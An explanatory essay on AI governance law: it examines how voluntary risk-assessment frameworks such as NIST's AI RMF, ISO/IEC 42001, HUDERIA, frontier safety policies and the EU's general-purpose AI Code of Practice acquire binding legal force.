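# When voluntary risk assessment methods gain binding force in AI regulation

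## What does it mean for a voluntary method to bind?

Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong with a product or activity, judging how likely and how serious each failure would be, and deciding whether to go ahead. The law has long required it of banks, food producers and aircraft makers. In artificial intelligence, most of the written methods came before the laws. They include a framework from a US standards agency, an international management standard, HUDERIA (the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the safety policies that AI developers write for themselves. Each began as a voluntary method, meaning a published procedure for identifying, analysing and judging risk that no law required anyone to use.

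Lawyers class such documents as soft law, meaning guidance, standards, codes and declarations that set expectations but are not legally enforceable in themselves. But legislators, procurement officers and judges have begun to rely on them. A statute may protect companies that follow a named method, or a large customer may require it. Once a company can no longer drop the method without serious legal or commercial consequences, the method has become a de facto obligation, even though it is still officially optional.

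### What a risk assessment contains

The methods differ in length and vocabulary, but their steps are much the same. An assessor identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, compares the result with the level of risk someone has decided to accept, adds safeguards where the risk is too high, and reviews the assessment when the product or its surroundings change.

One hazard of a model that is good at writing software is that criminals will use it to break into computer systems. To analyse this hazard, the developer tests how well the model finds and exploits security flaws, and estimates who would use the ability and against whom. Mitigation might mean restricting access or guarding the model against theft. Review means running the test again after further training. Between analysis and mitigation, the developer has to decide how much of this ability is too much, an awkward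 step that published methods tend to leave to whoever applies them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, wrote its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) for organisations of every size and sector. The framework defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Its core, also published online as NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture. "Map" covers the setting in which a system will operate and the people it may affect. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers responding to the risks found. NIST advises that AI systems "should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation". However, users may choose which parts to apply, and NIST warns them not to treat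 the actions as a checklist. The framework also prescribes no risk tolerance, so where no regulator or industry body has set one, the organisation has to define a reasonable tolerance for itself.

ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, comes from the International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart. It is a management system standard, so it concerns how an organisation runs itself and does not go into the details of particular AI applications. Its clauses use the word "shall" throughout, which looks compulsory but applies only to organisations that choose to conform. India adopted the text unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Under it an organisation must:

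- set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks;
- identify risks and assess their consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, along with their realistic likelihood where that applies;
- compare the results with its criteria and choose treatments;
- list the controls it needs and justify every inclusion and exclusion;
- have designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains;
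- repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when something significant changes.

That procedure is fuller than NIST's, and an auditor could check most of it. But the organisation still sets the criteria, so two companies could both conform while accepting very different amounts of risk.

A third kind of document is the frontier safety framework, which AI developers write for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what the developer will do when a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the field. Capability thresholds are central to these frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a capability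 threshold as the point at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a stated goal. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject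 them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

These thresholds are verbal, and people can argue about how many systems are "many" and which targets are "reasonably" defended. A threshold can also include a number. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, a model crosses the threshold when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

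### Degrees of binding force

Suppose a voluntary method contains the sentence "test the model for dangerous cyber capability before release". The law around this sentence can change while its wording stays the same. The table lists the usual legal positions of such a sentence, in rough order of legal pressure.

| Degree | What the sentence becomes | What a company that skips the test risks |
|---|---|---|
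| Pure guidance | Companies should run the test | No penalty; criticism, and possibly an awkward exhibit in a later lawsuit |
| Duty to consider | Companies must take the method into account | A penalty if it never looked at the method; none if it looked and had reasons to decline |
| Duty to disclose | Companies must publish whether they follow the method | Bad publicity if it admits the omission; a penalty if it hides or misstates it |
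| Safe harbour | Companies that run the test gain a legal defence | Losing that defence if someone brings a case |
| Presumption of conformity | Companies that run the test count as meeting a broader legal duty unless someone shows the contrary | Having to prove by other means that it met the duty |
| Contract term | The supplier promises its customer to run the test | Damages, or the loss of the contract |
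| Incorporation by reference | The law names the method and makes its contents compulsory | Breaking the law on the day of release, whether or not any harm follows |

NIST's framework started as pure guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on which the agency invited comments in November 2026, has the same status. Nobody fines a company for ignoring documents like these, but ignoring them can count against the company in court. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of American law for the Future of Privacy Forum, cites courts that have admitted advisory guidelines as evidence of the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company in a negligence case. If someone uses an untested model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers can ask why the developer left out a test that the government had recommended.

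A duty to consider a method is only slightly more binding. Montana requires companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers outside standards. A company could study the cyber test, record why it thought the test unnecessary, and still comply with a duty of that kind. Disclosure laws leave companies the same freedom but make their choices public. California and New York require frontier developers to publish how they deal with outside standards, and a developer that openly declines to follow one has met the disclosure requirement. It gets into legal trouble if it claims to run a test that it doesn't run.

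Safe harbours and presumptions of conformity both reward companies that follow the method, but they work differently. Texas offers a safe harbour to companies that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one. It is an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. The defence matters only if somebody might sue, so a company loses very little by skipping the test where enforcement is unlikely. A presumption of conformity is attached to a duty the company already has, and shifts the work of proving whether the company met it. Under a Washington bill, HB 2157, companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to conform with the statute. A company that skips the cyber test may still be in compliance under such a rule, but it has to prove this itself.

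Contracts are hard to rank by binding force. A contract term binds only the parties to it, and a developer that dislikes the term can decline the sale. But when the customer is a national government or a very large firm, declining may be unrealistic, and the term can then constrain the developer more than many statutes do. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) identifies four mechanisms that carry their own enforcement because they direct where money goes: procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence.

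Incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of a law or contract by naming it instead of copying it. Colorado's original AI Act came close to this. According to Fryc, it was the first US law to require companies deploying AI to run a risk management programme aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a recognised equivalent, although a state working group later proposed removing the outside standards. A New York bill, S 1169, would require conformity with NIST's framework or another standard chosen by the attorney general.

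A law can make compulsory only what a document contains, so the last row of the table is not necessarily the safest. NIST wrote its framework for voluntary use. Incorporating it into law would give legal weight to its general advice about testing before deployment, but the framework sets no pass mark for a cyber test and no limit on acceptable risk. A duty just to disclose the result of a precisely described test might well constrain a developer more. The document can also change after a law names it. NIST is revising the framework and notes that the White House instructed it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A legislature that names the framework therefore has to specify which edition it means.

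### What exactly becomes binding

Binding force also needs an object, and laws on AI risk have picked different ones.

A law can require firms to assess risk but leave the method open. Scholars of regulation call this management-based regulation. Firms must analyse their own risks and plan for them, but the rules don't prescribe the measures or the results. The EU AI Act imposes such a duty on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. European Commission guidelines, quoted in METR's template, add that providers must assess risk continuously throughout each model's life. Providers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice or by other means. Under this kind of duty, a developer that leaves out the cyber test must explain how else it assessed the cyber risk.

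If the law requires a developer to use a particular method, the developer must run any test that method includes, even if its own engineers think a different test would reveal more. Colorado's original act leaned towards such a duty, but its list of methods ended in "or a recognised equivalent", which left developers some choice.

A law can also require a company to follow a method that the company wrote itself. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer promises in its framework to run a cyber test before release, skipping the test becomes an offence because of that promise. If the developer promises only to "consider" testing, it is hard to see what it could violate.

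OpenAI's experience with a model called Astra shows how much depends on who interprets a company's framework. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. The company tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. By September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The 2025 framework had called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. If the framework is purely voluntary, OpenAI decides for itself whether pausing some activities and securing the rest satisfies that requirement, but under a law like California's, a regulator or a court might have to decide.

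A company can also rewrite its own framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was doing this after Astra came near the Critical threshold. A rewrite can make a framework stricter as easily as looser, and OpenAI was at that point running new monitoring with a compute overhead that Constantin put at about 20%. Companies can also divide their promises between documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, and keeps the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. This may let the company be more ambitious in the voluntary document, but it may also leave the more ambitious promises unenforceable.

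### Two expectations

People who want these methods to be binding expect companies to put more effort into assessment, because skipping it will have consequences. They also expect outsiders to be able to compare companies, because every company will have to cover the same topics. Finally, they expect that when something goes wrong, there will be a record of who accepted which risk.

Sceptics expect companies to promise less once a promise can cost them money, and to fill in whatever form the regulator checks. Sociologists of law call this symbolic compliance, where a firm adopts the outward signs of compliance, such as policies and reports, without changing the conduct they are supposed to govern. NIST itself cautions that people can game or oversimplify measures of AI risk.

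The frameworks that existed in 2025 can be used to support both the optimistic and the sceptical view. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their weightiest decisions, such as pausing development. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%. An optimist can see that gap as room for a legal requirement to improve the weaker frameworks. A sceptic can reply that companies use vague wording even before fines are likely, and that fines will give them another reason to do so. The scores can't show which view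 is right, because they measure only what companies had put on paper, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

METR's template closely follows the EU code and California's law, but METR says in an unusual disclaimer that it does not believe the example framework reduces risks to acceptable levels, or represents what METR would recommend if there were no regulation to satisfy. A draft template is little evidence of what companies will do, but it shows that a document can be written to fit the rules even when its author doubts that it would reduce risks enough.

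If the optimists are right, compulsory assessment should lead companies to test more, test earlier, and sometimes delay or change a product because of what they find. The sceptics would instead expect longer reports, weaker commitments, and much the same release decisions as without the requirement.

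## How can a treaty turn guidance into an obligation?

Treaties bind governments, while most guidance on risk assessment is meant for companies and public agencies. A treaty can therefore make such guidance compulsory only if governments pass the obligation on to them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has taken a cautious approach. Its binding treaty on AI requires governments to arrange for somebody to assess the risks, but its method for doing so, HUDERIA, is voluntary. Older treaties on food trade go further by referring to another body's voluntary standards, and governments have fought legal cases over what the reference means.

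### The duty in Article 16

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Under Article 16, each state that joins (a "Party") must "adopt or maintain measures" to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and probable the impacts are, apply repeatedly throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use and after significant changes. Each Party must also assess whether any uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

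A company cannot breach Article 16, because the duty falls on governments, which have wide discretion over what to ask of companies. The word "maintain" lets governments rely on laws they already have. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that the measures may include non-binding ones, such as guidance and circulars. Article 16 contains nothing as specific as the earlier example, "test the model for dangerous cyber capability before release". A government would have to decide that such a test was appropriate and that the danger was one to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

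The treaty gives governments the most freedom in how they deal with private companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to contractors acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, a state must address the risks but may choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. According to the explanatory report, voluntary measures can be enough, so a government could meet a binding obligation by encouraging companies to follow a voluntary method. The drafters expected states that chose "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach over time, and a state can amend its declaration at any time.

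The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces declarations by the EU and Ukraine (Overheid.nl, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*). The EU will apply the treaty's obligations to companies through its AI Act, while Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. The EU's choice is stricter, but it relies on a law that the EU had already passed, so it probably adds little to what companies in Europe have to do.

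States need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, although other international law still applies to those activities. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. It covers ordinary policing as long as national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security or defence. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. This exemption covers much of a frontier developer's work before a release, but according to the explanatory report, the design and development of a released system should in principle comply too.

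The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. In September 2026 the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reported 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Because of the three-month wait, ratifications in autumn 2026 could not have brought the treaty into force before January 2027. Until it is in force, signatories have only the general duty in international law not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they have signed.

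### How a HUDERIA assessment works

There are two layers of voluntary material below the binding duty. The first, the HUDERIA Methodology, describes the process in general terms. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024, after the treaty opened for signature. The second, the HUDERIA Model, supplies practical tools, such as lists of risk factors. Ministers approved its first part in February 2026, but the tools for consulting affected people were still unwritten when the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) came out in April.

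Suppose a city wants software that selects welfare claims for fraud investigation. The assessment would normally start with a context-based risk analysis (COBRA). The team records what the system is for, what data it will use, how much humans will be involved and whom it may affect. Then it looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm without necessarily causing it. Some come from the setting, such as a history of discriminatory investigations in the city. Others come from the design, such as training data that record whom officials suspected rather than who committed fraud. Still others come from the deployment, such as a failure to train caseworkers to overrule the software.

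The team next maps the possible impacts on particular rights and makes a first estimate of their probability and severity. HUDERIA divides severity into scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects, and for how long) and reversibility (how fully the victims could be restored to their earlier situation). If the city wrongly stops a payment, it can pay the money later, but an eviction caused by the missed payment is much harder to reverse.

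COBRA ends with triage. If the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, the team can stop there. The team can also conclude that the city should not build the system. HUDERIA has a list of "zero questions" to help with this decision, such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the city has the staff and money to deal with the risks.

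If the project passes triage, the team may move on to stakeholder engagement. The team identifies which groups the system could affect, considers what its members' backgrounds might lead them to overlook, sets objectives, chooses a form of consultation and carries it out. In the detailed risk and impact assessment that follows, the team asks how each harm could come about and uses what it has learned to rate scale, scope, reversibility and probability again. For example, if claimants explained that a suspended payment usually means missed rent within weeks, the team would raise its rating for scale.

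In the mitigation plan, the team ranks the harms by severity and probability and decides what to do about them. The city might have a caseworker check every flagged claim before any payment stops, and give claimants a fast appeal. In the iterative review, the team reopens the assessment when the system or its surroundings change, for example because the supplier has updated the software or a recession has changed who is claiming.

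This is a fuller account of harm to individuals than NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 provides, and HUDERIA is designed to work alongside both. But it shares their main gap, because no combination of ratings obliges the city to abandon the software. Users decide whether to combine the ratings with a numerical formula, a risk matrix or plain judgement, and they may reorder the elements or leave some out.

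### Could HUDERIA become binding anyway?

The Council of Europe took steps to keep the treaty from making HUDERIA binding. HUDERIA is described in its own text as "stand-alone, non-legally binding guidance" without legal effect, and it is not intended even as an aid to interpreting the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) already contained this disclaimer. States may adapt HUDERIA, use parts of it or choose something else, provided that they meet the treaty's baseline.

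Treaty interpretation offers a limited way for guidance to affect what a treaty requires. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters begin with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. The disclaimer makes it very hard to present HUDERIA itself as an agreement on what Article 16 means, but the Parties' practice could still show one. If nearly all of them came to screen public-sector AI with something like COBRA, and described this as their way of fulfilling Article 16, a government that did nothing comparable would have more trouble defending its record. The states' conduct would carry the legal weight, and HUDERIA would matter only because they had copied it.

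The explanatory report gives this argument some support because it links Article 16 to "a methodology with concrete and objective criteria" and to a uniform approach. But it leaves the choice of methodology to each state and says that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

It is unclear who would rule on the argument, because the treaty gives no court automatic jurisdiction. Parties must try to settle disputes about the treaty through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. In 2024, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints that the treaty lacked enforcement mechanisms.

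The European Court of Human Rights may be a more promising forum. It applies a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and hears complaints from individuals. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the court confirmed that it uses non-binding Council of Europe texts to interpret that convention. If the city's software wrongly cut off a family's income, the family's lawyers could cite HUDERIA as evidence of the precautions that European governments considered reasonable. The disclaimer about interpretation covers only the AI treaty, but the government's lawyers would surely quote the broader statement that HUDERIA has no legal effect. This route could work only against European states and would affect private companies only indirectly.

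State reports could give HUDERIA some influence without any court being involved. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each Party must report on how it applies the treaty to public bodies and private companies. A Conference of the Parties decides on the format and may make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. If the reporting form followed HUDERIA's four elements, a ministry that had used HUDERIA could fill it in easily, while a ministry that had used no method would have to leave some parts blank. The penalty would be embarrassment, and it would be slow to arrive because the first reports cannot fall due before January 2029.

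National law is the strongest route. A parliament could require public agencies to carry out HUDERIA assessments, or a ministry could write them into its contracts. The obligation would then come from domestic law, and the disclaimer would be irrelevant. The Basel accords on bank capital, which are also non-binding, acquired legal force through national rules of this kind. But HUDERIA uses many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and a legislature that copied them unchanged would require little more than thinking about the subject. To make the duty enforceable, it would have to specify which steps are compulsory, who checks them, and what result should stop a project.

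### Food standards and the World Trade Organization

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963, writes international food standards. Governments could adopt or ignore these standards until 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded with two agreements that give legal weight to international standards. The SPS Agreement covers food safety and animal and plant health, and names Codex as the source of food safety standards. The TBT Agreement covers other technical rules for products, such as labelling, and refers to international standards in general.

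| Provision | What it means for a government |
|---|---|
| SPS Article 3.1 | It must base its food safety measures on international standards, unless it wants more protection and can justify this |
| SPS Article 3.2 | If its measure conforms to an international standard, the measure is presumed lawful |
| SPS Article 5.1 | It must base its measures on a risk assessment, taking into account techniques that international organisations have developed |
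| TBT Article 2.4 | It must use relevant international standards as a basis for technical regulations, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim |

None of these provisions obliges a government to copy a Codex standard, but it is hard to say how closely a measure must follow one. In the first big test, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. Codex had standards for five of them, under which the meat was acceptable if farmers used the hormones properly. The WTO panel that first heard the case held that to "base" a measure on a standard meant to make it conform to that standard.

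In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, rejected the panel's reading. It held that a government can base a measure on a standard while adopting only some of the standard's elements. The panel's reading would have turned recommendations into binding norms, and the Appellate Body would not lightly assume that sovereign states had agreed to that. Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to a standard is presumed to comply with the treaty, though the other side can rebut that presumption. Governments also have the right to choose a higher level of protection than Codex standards offer.

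The Europeans still lost the case under Article 5.1, which the Appellate Body read as requiring a rational relationship between the ban and an assessment of the risk. Their general studies linked hormones to cancer but did not examine residues in meat from cattle treated with hormones to promote growth. The ruling did leave governments some latitude, since an assessment need not quantify the risk and may rely on a respectable minority of scientists. In *Japan–Apples* (2003), a WTO panel similarly held that a government must treat the international techniques as relevant but need not follow every part of them.

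So the standard remained optional, but the duty to assess the risk was binding. The force of that duty was still limited, as the Europeans kept their ban and, from 1999, accepted retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million a year of trade with the United States and C$11 million with Canada.

A reference to standards had more effect in *EC–Sardines* (2002). European law reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. A Codex standard allowed sellers to use the name for related species if they added a qualifier such as "Pacific sardines" or "Peruvian sardines". Peru, which exports a different species, complained under TBT Article 2.4. The Appellate Body held that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts, and that the standard counted whether or not Codex had adopted it by consensus. But it placed the burden of proof on Peru, which had to show that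 the standard would be effective and appropriate for the European aims. Peru did so, and the EU changed its law.

### What happened to Codex

Once Codex texts could decide trade disputes, governments had more reason to fight over them. The hormone standards passed in July 1995, six months after the WTO agreements took effect, by 33 votes to 29 with 7 abstentions. The United States and Canada then relied on those standards in their case. In 2012 the Commission voted 69 to 67 to adopt residue limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. UN-appointed scientists had judged the limits safe, but the EU and China had bans on the drug.

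Political scientists have mostly attributed this to the link with the WTO. Veggeland and Borgen (2005), in *Negotiating International Food Standards*, argued that governments brought trade interests and WTO-style bargaining into what had been a more technical forum. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argued more broadly that voluntary bodies are useful partly because governments can deliberate there without committing themselves, and that a link to binding law can destroy this advantage when powerful states disagree.

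The WTO link probably did make Codex more political, but mainly on subjects where large exporters and importers already disagreed. The evidence comes largely from a few heated disputes, and hormones were divisive before the WTO existed. The Commission had voted down similar standards in 1991. Codex has also continued to adopt most of its texts by consensus, including its guidance on hazard analysis in food plants. Some of the extra attention was good for Codex. Countries that had taken little interest in it now had a reason to send delegates, and in 2003 its parent agencies launched a fund to help poorer countries take part.

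### Could trade law do the same for AI standards?

TBT Article 2.4 already applies to any AI standard that meets its conditions. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO under the TBT Agreement in 2021. If a relevant international standard existed and a government wrote safety rules for AI in medical devices or cars without using it, another government could demand to know why.

However, the agreement covers rules for goods, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot sold as an online service. Its technical regulations also concern the characteristics of products and how firms make them, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages itself. In *US–Tuna II* (2012), the Appellate Body also held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members, and rejected a body that new members could join only if the existing members agreed to invite them. ISO would probably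 pass this test, but NIST would not, because it is a national agency. HUDERIA would probably fail too, since full membership of the Council of Europe is open only to European states, and outsiders that did not help negotiate its AI treaty need the unanimous consent of the Parties to join.

Article 2.4 does not oblige any government to regulate AI, but it gives those that do a reason to stay close to the international text. A country that wanted a compulsory cyber test with a pass mark might have to explain why a standard without one was not good enough. It could reasonably answer that a standard that lets each company choose its own acceptable risk may well be ineffective for protecting the public. But companies and governments that expect such disputes have an incentive to keep strict tests out of the international standard, while those that favour strict rules have an incentive to get them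 in. The Codex votes suggest how negotiations over the standard might go.

Enforcement of WTO rules is weaker than in the 1990s. The Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has often been able to stall the case by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear.

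Most international statements on AI have no link to binding law. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that signed could therefore skip the outside tests and say it had not considered them appropriate. Article 16 of the treaty also qualifies testing with "where appropriate", but countries that join will at least have to report on what they have done.

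## Why do companies follow the EU's voluntary code of practice?

Unlike the Council of Europe's treaty, the EU's AI Act puts duties directly on companies. For the most capable general-purpose models, it also provides for a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Most of the large developers have signed it. They must comply with the Act whether or not they sign, and for most of them the code is probably the easiest way to show that they do.

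### The duties behind the code

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack.

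These duties took effect in August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The duties are binding, but Article 55 doesn't specify which systemic risks to assess or how thoroughly.

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that supply the detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of this code, and around a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on the drafts. The Commission and the member states' representatives judged the code adequate in August 2025.

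### From a list of risks to a release decision

The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and a longer one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing risk and applies it to each model.

The developer first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to shut down a chain of hospitals.

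To analyse the cyber risk, the developer would collect evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as research on past attacks, and then test the model itself. It would work out how an attack could unfold and estimate its probability and severity. After release it would keep monitoring for signs that the estimate was wrong. Under the code, independent outside evaluators should generally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A signatory would therefore find it very hard to justify skipping the cyber test used as the example so far.

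Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set beforehand. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss things and safeguards can fail. It commits not to proceed as planned if the risk is unacceptable. It might add safeguards or hold the model back, and then assess the risk again. It explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office.

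This goes further than HUDERIA, which doesn't require anyone to stop, whatever the result. But each developer still sets its own tiers, much as companies set their own criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Office could object that a company's tiers were too lax to satisfy Article 55, but the Act contains no figure for deciding whether they were.

### What a signature is worth

Under Article 55, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) confirmed this when it amended the Act in July 2026. The AI Office could therefore accept that a company had followed the code and still find that it had broken the law. That would embarrass the Commission, which has called the code adequate,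 so a signatory that follows the code is probably safer in practice than the Act guarantees.

The Commission used to be able to strengthen a code by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under the supervision of member states. Approval would have given the code "general validity" across the EU, though it was never very clear what this would have meant for companies that had refused to sign. The Omnibus removed the power, on the reasoning that documents with so little legal effect don't need formal approval. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and it can still write its own common rules if it finds one inadequate.

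Signing can also affect fines. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account the commitments a company made under a code. The article leaves open whether they raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that a company gets some credit for commitments it kept, but one that signed and then ignored the code would struggle to claim that it hadn't known what was expected.

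Companies that don't sign the code must show that they comply by "alternative adequate means". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that Commission guidelines promise signatories increased trust, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The guidelines also suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the code. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed or to be complying with the code's three chapters in another way. If so, the AI Office uses the code to judge even companies that rejected it, and refusing to sign saves them less work than it might seem.

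### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, along with some smaller companies. Google signed but complained that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, and that parts of the code might depart from EU copyright law or expose trade secrets. No big Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The first complaint is hard to assess, because a company without the code has even less idea of what the AI Office will accept. The second has some substance, because Article 55 doesn't mention safety margins or outside evaluators, and a company may reasonably prefer arguing about what the law requires to promising more. In May 2026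 Christoph still described Meta as the most prominent non-signatory.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

These choices suggest that companies compared the burden of following each chapter with the burden of proving compliance without it. Several developers already had frontier safety frameworks, so signing the safety chapter meant extending and documenting work they had at least described in public. Copyright rules, however, threatened their access to training data. This calculation is hard to separate from public relations, since refusing to sign a safety document looks bad, and the companies' own statements are weak evidence of their motives.

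### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, get access to models for testing, and require companies to reduce risks. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall. Christoph also describes a procedure borrowed from competition law. If a company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, whether or not the company has signed the code.

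In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and said they would continue. But it soon used its formal powers too. According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

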